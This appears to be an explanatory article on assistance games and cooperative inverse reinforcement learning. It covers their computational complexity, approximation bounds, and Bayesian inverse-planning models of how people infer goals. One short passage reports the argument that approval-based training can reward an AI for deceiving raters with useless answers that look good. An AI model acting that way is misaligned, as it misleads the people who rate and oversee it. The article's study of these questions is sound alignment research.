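# Can cognitive models of goal inference make assistance games tractable?

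## What is an assistance game, and why would anyone want to solve one?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working towards the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. The system, called the robot or the assistant in this literature, has to infer the goal from what the person does or says, and help in the meantime. Roboticists use these games to design machines that share a workspace with people. AI safety researchers use them to study how a system could serve a purpose that nobody has managed to write down. Solving a game means finding the best way to act in it, which takes so much computation that researchers long kept to very small cases. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work considered fewer than twenty possible goals. Cognitive scientists have developed detailed models of how people infer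 each other's goals, and these might reduce the computation needed.

### Decisions, hidden states and beliefs

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent sees the current state in full, so its plan, called a policy, only has to specify what to do in each state.

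A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a Markov decision process with part of the state hidden. The chooser does not know which state it is in, so it has to choose actions based on everything it has seen so far. It usually summarises that history as a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the hidden part might be, and revises the belief by Bayes' rule as observations come in. It can then treat the belief as the state and plan over beliefs. This makes the space much bigger, because even if the hidden part has only two possible values, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1. Each action also changes both the world and what the chooser will know at the next step. Planning that accounts for both effects is called belief-space planning.

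### The game and its two players

The definition that most later work uses comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A game has the following parts:

- $S$, the states of the world, which both players can see;
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the person and to the assistant;
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state given the current one and both actions;
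- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters, of which one, $\theta$, holds for the whole game and only the person sees it;
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, a single reward function that pays both players the same amount;
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, a prior over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

The parameter θ can be anything that specifies the task. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding job it could be the set of tests the finished program should pass. In the Minecraft building game they studied, it is the complete grid of blocks the person has in mind.

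Before the first move chance draws a starting state and a θ. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The assistant earns the shared reward without observing it, since otherwise it could read the goal off its own score. Its policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h)$ therefore depends on the history $h$ of states and actions, while the person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ can depend on the goal directly. What the pair can expect to achieve together is

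$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the prior, over both players' choices and over chance in the world. An optimal pair of policies makes $J$ as large as possible. If the person's policy is held fixed, the assistant policy that makes $J$ largest is its best response.

The details vary between papers. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), for example, the person moves first in each round and the assistant replies. What the person's policy may depend on matters more. The version above simplifies this by including only $s$ and θ. In the result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, the best policies depend on the state and on the assistant's current belief. This makes sense because a person who can tell that the assistant has the wrong idea will want to correct it.

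### From hidden goals to a cooperative game

The idea predates the term "assistance game". Alan Fern and colleagues began publishing on it in 2007, and *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the full account. They called their model a hidden-goal MDP. A user picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or computer folders to find. The assistant sees the world and the user's actions but never the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can choose to do nothing. Formally, each goal defines its own MDP, all the MDPs share the same states, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. Fern and colleagues tested the approach with human subjects in two game-like environments and on a folder navigator that offered shortcuts to the user's likely destination. They reported that it reduced users' effort substantially with a modest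 amount of computation.

That model represents the user as a fixed policy that "need not be optimal in any sense" and takes no account of being watched. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed this. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour, and saw two problems with using it to build helpful machines. First, a robot that adopts the reward function it learns from a coffee drinker would try to get coffee for itself. That is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward. Second, the method assumes that the person is trying to do the task efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A person who knew the robot was learning would slow down, explain, and show it where the spare filters are. They therefore made the person a second player, who can give up some immediate reward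 to inform the assistant.

Their office-supplies example shows the effect. A person values paperclips at θ and staples at 1 − θ each, and can make two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone acting as if alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, and a robot that reads this as a preference for staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9. Making one of each earns the person only 1.00, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 therefore gains about 4. The same comparison across all values of θ shows that the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas someone ignoring the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

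### Turning the game into a one-player problem

Cooperative problems in which several players each hold private information are in general even harder than POMDPs. An assistance game is easier than the general case because only θ is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any such game can be rewritten as a POMDP with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players. But each of the coordinator's moves includes a complete rule telling the person what to do under every possible θ, so with 10 human actions and 20 goals there are $10^{20}$ such rules to consider at each step. The construction also assumes that one can program the person, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is not feasible.

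The more practical route is to fix a human model, an assumed rule by which the person's goal produces their actions and words. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding a best response to a fixed human policy is the same as solving a single-agent POMDP, though Fern's hidden-goal model already had essentially this form. As Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL, θ is treated as an unobserved part of the state and the person's behaviour as part of how the world changes, so what happens next depends on θ. This leaves one decision maker with a hidden variable, so any POMDP method applies. The solution is only a best response to the model, and a person who behaves differently may get poor help.

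### Why not simply train on approval?

Most AI assistants have instead come from a pipeline that ends in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards those they would rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that raters make mistakes, so training can reward deception when a useless answer fools them. They add that scoring one response at a time discourages the model from asking what the user meant, because a confident guess tends to look better than a question.

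In an assistance game the score depends on θ itself. Pleasing a person with the wrong result adds nothing to $J$, so the robot gains nothing by misleading them. Designers also don't have to add a bonus for asking questions. In Shah's example on TalkRL, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask, and then add the filling. A system that must settle what Alice wants before it acts cannot express that plan. It also cannot tell which questions matter, so it might ask what colour she would paint her house. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises a related argument that a robot can have reason to leave its off-switch working if it is unsure of the person's wishes and treats an attempt to switch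 it off as evidence about them.

These are properties of optimal play inside the model, so whether they hold in practice depends on how much of the model is true. The assistant never observes θ and learns about it only through its model of the human. If that model is bad, the assistant could confidently serve the wrong goal without intending to deceive anyone.

It is also unclear what the formalism is for. A deployed system works with a person whose goal it cannot see, but during training there is mostly no such person. On TalkRL, Shah distinguished how a system is trained from what the trained system does, and said his own paper was about the latter. He thought human feedback could be used to train a system that then behaves like a good player of an assistance game, so the two approaches are not simply rivals. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, interviewed by the podcast AXRP (2021), called assistance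 games primarily an analytical tool. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to such games would by itself do much about existential risk, because the methods then available for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for systems powerful enough to pose that risk.

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who had worked on a variant in which people discover their own preferences by experience, gives a harsher verdict. It argues that the formalisms were too hard to apply to large models and were not very fruitful as theory either, and that by 2022 a much cruder method, with no human acting alongside the AI, had become the default. But Laidlaw and colleagues have trained an assistant for a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan,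 Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two players meet repeatedly. The complaint about difficulty can at least be examined piece by piece, starting with the human model.

### A rule for how people act

The commonest human model is Boltzmann rationality. Write $Q(s, a; \theta)$ for the total reward that the person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and carrying on sensibly afterwards, if the goal is θ. The model then sets

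$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta)\big)}.$$

Better actions are exponentially more likely, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 every action is equally probable, so nothing can be inferred from behaviour. In the limit of infinite β, the person always takes a best action. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) presents the formula as a common case of the Luce choice rule, an established model of choice in psychology and econometrics. If there are ten equivalent ways to put down a block, the formula gives each its own share of the probability, so Lazarski and Fisac merge equivalent actions before applying it.

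A small example shows how the assistant uses such a model. Somebody comes into the kitchen wanting either tea or soup, and the assistant starts at 50/50. The person walks to the kettle. Suppose the human model gives this a probability of 0.8 if they want tea and 0.4 if they want soup, since soup may need boiling water too. Bayes' rule weights each prior by the probability of what happened and rescales:

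$$P(\text{tea} \mid \text{kettle}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

How far the belief moves depends on β. Suppose the person could go only to the kettle or the cupboard, and the figures above came from β = 1. Doubling β while keeping the value of each option the same changes 0.8 and 0.4 to about 0.94 and 0.31, which raises the belief in tea to 0.75. With β = 0, the belief stays at one half. The designer has to supply β, and a higher value is not always better. In a simulated navigation task where the person demonstrates and the robot learns, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it expected the person to be somewhat noisy. A robot that expects only noise learns nothing from the demonstration, and if it expects perfection, many different goals predict the same path.

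### What "hard to solve" means

Computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input in the worst case. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in at most some fixed power of the input size, and these problems count as tractable here. For an input of size 50, a program that takes $n^3$ steps finishes in 125,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs more than a thousand trillion.

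NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, it is easy to check that a timetable has no clashes, but it may be hard to produce one. PSPACE contains all of NP, along with any other problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially, however long it runs. Typical PSPACE problems resemble deciding whether a player can force a win in a game, however the opponent replies at each turn. An assistant planning several turns ahead faces a similar problem, since it needs a good response to whatever the person might do next.

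A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem, and most theorists expect, without proof, that none exists. Finding the best assistant policy in Fern's model is PSPACE-complete, even with a finite list of goals. Such results concern the worst case and don't establish how hard it is to solve the cases people care about.

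### Three computations

Solving an assistance game involves three separate tasks, and a method can make one of them easy without making the others any easier.

The assistant needs a set of candidate goals. In the kitchen there were only two, which a designer can enter by hand. No program can enumerate $10^{400}$ possible buildings, so the assistant needs a way to propose a manageable number of plausible ones or to represent the whole set compactly.

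It also has to weigh the candidates, as in the kettle calculation. Applying Bayes' rule is trivial, and finding the 0.8 and the 0.4 takes most of the computation. Under Boltzmann rationality they come from $Q$, which is found by solving a planning problem to work out what a person with that goal would do from here. With twenty goals, it has to solve twenty planning problems, and it may have to solve them again in a new situation.

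Finally, the assistant has to choose an action despite its remaining uncertainty. Suppose it is now two-thirds sure the person wants tea, and has time for one errand. Fetching a tea bag is worth 1 if the person wants tea and −1 if they want soup, which averages to 1/3. Boiling more water is worth 0.5 either way, so it is better than acting on the best guess. Asking first is better still, because it loses 0.2 for the interruption but lets the assistant run the right errand, worth 1, for a net value of 0.8. Even with perfectly accurate weights, the assistant would still have to work out what to do after each possible answer, and in a longer task every answer leads to another round of the same calculation.

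## How hard is it to solve an assistance game exactly?

The kitchen assistant had time for only one errand. If the interaction instead lasts ten turns and the person has five actions to choose from on each, there are $5^{10}$ possible sequences of the person's actions, nearly ten million, and a complete plan needs a response to each. The problem may still be easier than this count suggests, because a clever method might find the best next action without going through every sequence. Complexity theorists have looked for such methods, and for proofs that none exist, in models ranging from very general to quite narrow. Assistance games fall somewhere in between, and their difficulty depends a good deal on what the designer assumes about the person.

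### Two planners or one

In the decentralised POMDP, the most general of these models, two or more agents share a reward, but each must act on its own observations alone. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint plan for even two such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete (the result dates from 2000). NEXP resembles NP, except that a program may take exponential time to check a proposed solution. P is known to differ from NEXP, so no polynomial-time method can solve this problem. Whether P differs from NP or PSPACE is still open, so a polynomial-time method for a PSPACE-complete problem is very unlikely but not ruled out.

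The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square board so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment shows each agent the coordinates of one square, and each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. To be sure of avoiding this penalty, they need to agree on a tiling of the entire board beforehand. The board can be vast even if the problem's description is short, because coordinates take few digits. With 20 binary digits for each coordinate, the board has about a trillion squares.

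An assistance game is a special case of this model, so it can't be harder. It may well be easier, because the puzzle depends on each agent knowing something that the other doesn't. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in a longer paper of the same title, showed that the problem is just as hard when the two agents' observations together reveal the full state. But in an assistance game, the person's observations reveal the full state on their own and include everything the assistant sees. The only hidden information, θ, never changes.

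With a single decision maker, the difficulty drops to PSPACE, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). Polynomial-time methods find the best policy when the decision maker can see the state, but the problem is PSPACE-complete when part of the state is hidden. They also showed that, even after unlimited computation before deployment, an assistant with polynomial time and memory at each step most likely could not carry out the best policy in general.

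Both results assume a limit on the number of steps. Without one, solving a POMDP exactly is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it in every case. The same is true of the decentralised version, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) presents a method that gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time. Discounting helps explain why this is possible. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 104 steps adds less than 0.1 to a total that could reach 20, so a planner can ignore those later steps but must still solve a 104-step problem.

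An approximate answer would often be enough, but *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that even approximation is intractable in general. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time method can estimate the best achievable value of every POMDP to within a fixed fraction, however generous the fraction. The proof uses games that a player wins either almost always or almost never. Suppose the chance of winning with best play is either above 0.999 or below 0.001, and telling which is PSPACE-hard. A method that reliably reported between 1% and 100% of the true value would return more than 0.009 for the winnable games and less than 0.001 for the others, so it would tell them apart. For policies that react only to the latest observation, even matching the average policy is infeasible unless P = NP. Existing algorithms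 are both fast and close to optimal on many instances, as Lusena and colleagues note, but no algorithm can be expected to guarantee both on every instance.

The problem is less severe when an assistance game has few goals. Suppose that rewards are never negative and that the person's policy is fixed. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, which is easy to solve. It can therefore compute the best expected reward under each goal, multiply that by the goal's probability, and pursue only the goal with the largest product. With $N$ goals, this earns at least $1/N$ of the best possible total, because that total is at most the sum of the $N$ products and the largest product is at least their average. This guarantees half the optimum for two goals and 5% for twenty, but for $10^{400}$ goals the guarantee is too small to be useful.

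All these results also measure time against the size of a description that lists every state, but real tasks rarely come in that form. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, considers tasks described by yes/no facts, such as whether a sandcastle has a moat, so that $n$ facts stand for $2^n$ states. Only 1,329 such facts are needed to tell $10^{400}$ buildings apart, since $2^{1329}$ is slightly larger than $10^{400}$. The paper cites earlier work showing that planning for tasks in this form is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, even when the chooser sees everything. If the plan may last only polynomially many steps, planning is PSPACE-complete. When an assistant's task is described this way, planning may therefore be intractable even for a single known goal.

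### The coordinator's rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned an assistance game into a POMDP by imagining a coordinator that sees only what both players see. The coordinator can't see what the person wants, so it gives them a rule such as "add bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". In a general decentralised problem, the coordinator would have to treat each agent's whole history of private observations as hidden, and those histories grow at every step. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, so the coordinator only has to track the visible state and the robot's belief about θ.

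The drawback is the number of rules. With 5 human actions and 20 goals, there are $5^{20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, and the planner has to combine each of them with each of the robot's actions. It can reuse the same memory for each rule, so a game with a limited number of steps is still in PSPACE. But a computer that tested a million rules a second would need three years to go through them once.

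Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that nearly all of this work is unnecessary. A Bellman update is the basic step of most planning algorithms, which work backwards from the end of the task and compute the value of acting now from the values already found for later. When the planner reaches a given step, it therefore already has candidate plans for the robot that specify how it will respond to each thing the person might do. Write $v(a^H)$ for the plan that the robot follows after seeing the action $a^H$, and $\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta)$ for the value of that plan from state $s'$ if the goal is θ. A person who wants θ can then value each action by

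$$Q_H(s, \theta, a^H) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta),$$

and should take the action with the highest value. Once the robot's replies are fixed, what the person should do if they want soup has no bearing on what they should do if they want a sandwich. The planner can settle each goal separately. With 5 actions and 20 goals, this means computing 100 values for each candidate plan, and it never has to search the $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each step takes less time and memory by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

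The person in this calculation still anticipates how the robot will react, so the calculation preserves the full cooperative game. The update also makes it easier to model the person realistically. The coordinator's version assumes that the person always picks the best action, whereas this update lets the planner use any rule that turns the values $Q_H$ into probabilities, including Boltzmann rationality.

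Malik and colleagues tested this on a cooking game in which a person and a robot add ingredients to a meal and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients, exact planning took the following times:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
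| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding a third recipe made the standard method almost ninety times slower, whereas the modified method slowed only gradually as recipes were added.

With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish in two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Adding ingredients makes the problem harder because both players have more actions, and the robot needs a reply to everything the person might do. If each player has three actions, the robot has 3 one-step plans, 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans, before the algorithm discards those that are never best. The modified method removes the search over the person's rules, but it still has to search over the robot's plans.

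For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues applied the same idea to POMCP, a search method that samples possible futures instead of enumerating plans. They report handling a version of the game with about $10^{10}$ states. Sampling doesn't guarantee an exact answer within a fixed time, but the values converge to the correct ones as the number of samples grows. With four recipes and four ingredients, where a correct meal is worth 1, the modified search averaged 0.63 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP.

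### Agreeing on a code

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that planning for both players is NP-hard even in a one-round game, where the person sees θ and acts, the robot responds, and the game ends. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will find another shortcut for the robot's side that always finds the optimum.

Their proof uses a simplified game in which the person's actions only send signals. The person has, in effect, $k$ buttons. The assistant has a longer list of actions, each of which satisfies some goals and not others, and the two must decide beforehand which action each button will trigger. If all goals are equally likely, they should choose the $k$ actions that together satisfy the most goals. With 20 buttons and 100 actions, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible selections. This is the maximum coverage problem, and it was already known to be NP-hard to guarantee more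 than a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best coverage. The same limit therefore applies to assistance games.

Efficient methods can reach that limit. Each extra button adds less than it would on its own, because the other buttons already serve some of the same goals. Functions with this property are called submodular, and there are good approximate methods for maximising them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use these methods in their repeated game, where the pair's average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

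The hard part is jointly choosing a code that links the person's goals to their actions. If the assistant knows which action the person would take for each goal, a one-round game is easy. For each action, it computes the posterior over goals and picks the reply with the highest expected reward. A designer can therefore avoid the difficulty by taking the person's behaviour as given, as Alan Fern's group did in their model.

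### When the person's behaviour is given

Fern and colleagues proved that solving their hidden-goal model over many rounds is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect on the world. By comparison, a general POMDP with predictable effects is only NP-complete. In the hidden-goal model, the person's unpredictable choices still introduce randomness.

The proof starts from logical formulas that alternate "for every" with "there exists". A small example is "for every $x$ there exists a $y$ such that ($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$)", which is true because $y$ can always be the opposite of $x$. Deciding whether a long formula of this kind is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Fern and colleagues turn any such formula into a problem for an assistant:

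1. Each bracketed clause is a possible goal. The person picks one at random and keeps it secret.
2. The variables receive their values in order. The person sets each "for every" variable by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets each "there exists" variable.
3. At the end, the assistant earns 1 if the secret clause is true and 0 if it is false.

If the formula is true, the assistant can respond to the coin tosses so that every clause is true, and it always earns 1. If the formula is false, then whatever the assistant does, some sequence of tosses leaves a clause false, and that clause might be the secret one. The assistant's best expected reward is therefore 1 exactly when the formula is true, so a fast way to find the best policy would also be a fast way to tell whether a formula is true. In the small example, the assistant waits for $x$, sets $y$ to the opposite and earns 1 every time.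 If it had to set $y$ first, $x$ would match $y$ half the time, making one of the two clauses false. That clause would be the secret one half the time, so the assistant's expected reward would be only 3/4.

The people in this proof toss coins that have nothing to do with what they want, and the assistant learns nothing useful about their goal until it is too late to act on it. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with those likely to come up in practice, where someone who wants tea will usually take steps to get it. The proof rules out a method that works for every conceivable person, but it leaves open whether people who act sensibly are easier to help.

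### Help that cannot hurt

To find out, Fern and colleagues defined a narrower model, the helper-action MDP. It excludes people who would struggle without help, people who ignore good help, and harmful help. For each action $a_i$ that the person could take, the assistant has a matching helper action $h_i$, such as opening a particular door or offering a shortcut to a particular folder. In every state $s$, a person with goal $g$ has a set of acceptable actions, $\Pi(s, g)$. If $a_i$ is in that set, a person who receives $h_i$ always takes $a_i$, and the assistant gets a reward of 1. Otherwise the person takes one of their own acceptable actions and the assistant gets 0, so the wrong help harms neither of them.

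An assistant that knew the goal would have every suggestion accepted. Regret, the shortfall against such an assistant, is therefore the number of rejected suggestions.

These restrictions do not by themselves make the worst case easier. A random environment can supply the randomness that came from the person in the earlier proof, so finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete. If the environment is predictable and there is a constant limit on how many actions a person finds acceptable in any situation, minimising the largest possible number of rejections is only NP-complete.

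Solving an assistance game exactly gets much easier if the person has only one acceptable action for each state and goal. Such a person does the same thing whatever the assistant suggests, so a suggestion cannot change what happens next or what the assistant learns from it. Fern and colleagues prove that the assistant then maximises the expected reward by always suggesting the action the person is most likely to accept now, without looking ahead. If the person has two acceptable actions, a suggestion can influence which one they take, so looking ahead may help.

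When the person has one acceptable action and the environment is predictable, a polynomial-time method also minimises the worst-case number of rejections. It arranges the paths to all the goals as a tree and computes the tree's rank. A leaf has rank 0. A node takes the highest rank among its children, plus one if two or more of them tie for highest. Sixteen goals at the ends of four successive two-way choices give a rank of 4, so in the worst case the assistant could be wrong at every choice. If the same goals branch off one by one from a single corridor, the rank is only 1, because the assistant can keep suggesting the corridor until the person turns off it.

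### Counting the rejections

The most encouraging result covers every helper-action problem, including the PSPACE-complete ones. Fern and colleagues ask how badly a short-sighted policy can do, rather than look for the best possible policy. Their rule keeps a list $C$ of the goals that are consistent with everything the person has done so far. For each action $a$, it adds up the prior probabilities of the goals in $C$ for which $a$ would be acceptable, then suggests the action with the largest sum. It ignores how the suggestion will affect later steps. It also doesn't use the full posterior, because the goals in $C$ keep their original relative weights.

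The proof shows that every rejection at least halves the prior probability of the goals that remain. Suppose the goals in $C$ have total prior probability $M$, and that the suggested action is acceptable for goals with total probability $p$. The person rejects it and does something else. Two things follow:

- The goals that remain all accept what the person did. Their total probability is at most $p$, since otherwise the rule would have suggested that action instead.
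- None of them accepts the suggestion, because a person with such a goal would have taken it. Their total probability is therefore at most $M - p$.

The smaller of $p$ and $M - p$ is never more than $M/2$. After $n$ rejections, the goals in $C$ have a total prior probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $g$ is always among them, so its own prior probability $P(g)$ is at most $2^{-n}$, which means that $n \le \log_2 (1/P(g))$. Averaging over goals gives

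$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rejections}] \;\le\; \sum_{g} P(g) \log_2 \frac{1}{P(g)} = H(P),$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the prior, the standard measure in bits of how uncertain it is.

For 20 equally likely goals, the entropy is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3. It is smaller if some goals are more likely than others. If one folder has probability 0.81 and nineteen others have 0.01 each, the assistant should expect at most about 1.5 rejections. The bound is reasonably tight. In the example with sixteen goals and four two-way choices, no assistant can do better than chance at any of the choices, so the best assistant should expect two rejections, while the bound is four.

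For $10^{400}$ equally likely goals, the number in Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, the bound is about 1,329. This is small for so many goals, but it is useful only if the task is long enough. Over 5,000 steps, the assistant could expect the person to accept at least 3,671 suggestions, but over 1,000 steps the bound doesn't guarantee that the person will accept any.

The bound also doesn't count computing time. At each step the rule sums over all the remaining goals, which requires knowing which actions are acceptable for each. The assistant still has to find and weigh the candidate goals, which can itself be intractable.

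The halving argument depends heavily on the restrictions. The assistant can guess freely because its help is harmless. In the kitchen, fetching the tea bag for someone who wanted soup cost 1, and with costs like that a short-sighted assistant could do worse than one that did nothing. The person must also be competent and never turn down good help, because the assistant treats each rejection as proof that the suggestion would not have served the person's goal. If the person overlooks a useful shortcut even once, the assistant can permanently rule out the true goal. The argument also doesn't apply to a Boltzmann-rational person, who takes any action with some probability whatever the goal, so no action rules out a goal and the list never gets shorter. Fern and colleagues report no similar guarantee for hidden-goal MDPs in general.

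They do allow for a mistaken prior. If goals really follow the distribution $P$ but the assistant uses $P'$, the same proof gives at most $\log_2 (1/P'(g))$ rejections when the goal is $g$. The average over the true distribution is

$$\sum_g P(g) \log_2 \frac{1}{P'(g)} = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P'), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_g P(g) \log_2 \frac{P(g)}{P'(g)}.$$

The extra term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. An assistant that knows nothing about the twenty folders can treat them as equally likely, and it will never get more than 4.3 rejections, whatever the true goal is. For the person with one favourite folder, this raises the bound on the average from 1.5 to 4.3. The opposite mistake leads to a higher bound. If all twenty folders are equally likely but the assistant gives one of them a probability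 of 0.81 and each of the others 0.01, the bound rises from 4.3 to 6.3. If it gives the true goal one chance in a million, it could get up to 19 rejections, and if the true goal is missing from its list, the bound is infinite.

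## How does Bayesian inverse planning infer a goal from actions?

Under Fern and colleagues' short-sighted rule, one careless step by the person can permanently eliminate the true goal. People are slower to rule out each other's goals. Someone who sees a colleague walk past the kitchen and then turn back might suspect that she wants coffee without being sure. Bayesian inverse planning is an influential account of how people make such inferences. The observer works out how a roughly rational person would pursue each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to find which goals best explain what the person did. An assistant could weigh its candidate goals in the same way, using a planner to produce figures like the 0.8 and 0.4 in the kettle example.

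### Planning forwards to reason backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the idea on people watching a dot move through a maze. Their model has three parts:

1. A prior gives the probability of each goal before the dot moves. There might be three marked squares, all equally likely.
2. A planner predicts what the dot would do for each goal. The maze is an MDP in which every step costs 1, or √2 if it is diagonal, until the dot reaches its goal. Standing still also costs 1. The planner finds the cheapest way to the goal from every square and turns the costs into action probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
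3. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each goal $g$ by the probability of every action so far:

$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi_H(a_k \mid s_k, g).$$

Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between the dot and two goals, A above and B below. The whole path through the gap is 12 units long to A and 10 to B, while the path round the top of the wall is 11 units long to A and 13 to B. If the route is modelled as a single choice with β = 1, a dot heading for A goes round the wall with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and a dot heading for B does so with probability $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 0.05. An observer who starts at 50/50 and sees the dot go round should be 94% sure of A. Without the gap, every dot would have to go round, so an observer who saw the same movement should stay at 50/50.

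### Changes of mind and stops on the way

Now the dot clears the wall and steps towards B. Suppose this step has probability 0.8 if the goal is B and 0.1 if it is A. If the goal can't change, the observer must treat either the detour or the step as a mistake, and the probability of B rises only to 34%. Baker and colleagues therefore tried a version of the model in which the dot may choose a goal afresh after each step. With a 25% chance of this, older evidence counts for less and B reaches 62%. With a 100% chance, only the latest step matters and B reaches 89%. They used the 100% case as a rival to inverse planning, because other researchers had suggested that people read intentions from simple motion cues.

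In another version, the final goal stays fixed but the dot may stop along the way. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) uses a prior in which the dot adds a stop with some fixed probability, picks its square at random, and may then add another. Each stop lowers the prior probability of the whole goal, stops included, so noise explains a small wobble better than a stop does, but a stop is the better explanation if the dot makes a long detour through the same square from several starting points.

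Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were aliens and ran three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched 99 animations that paused partway and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. The animations differed in the position of one goal, whether the wall had a gap, and the alien's path. In the second, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together. The researchers fitted each model's parameters to part of the data and tested the model on the rest.

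| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The correlations are high, but in the first experiment a model that used only the latest move matched people's ratings almost as well as inverse planning did. In most of the animations the alien headed straight for its goal, so the two models made similar predictions. They differed when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. People evidently do use the whole path, because when the alien had gone round the wall despite the gap, they rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one, whereas the latest-move model's ratings were about equal.

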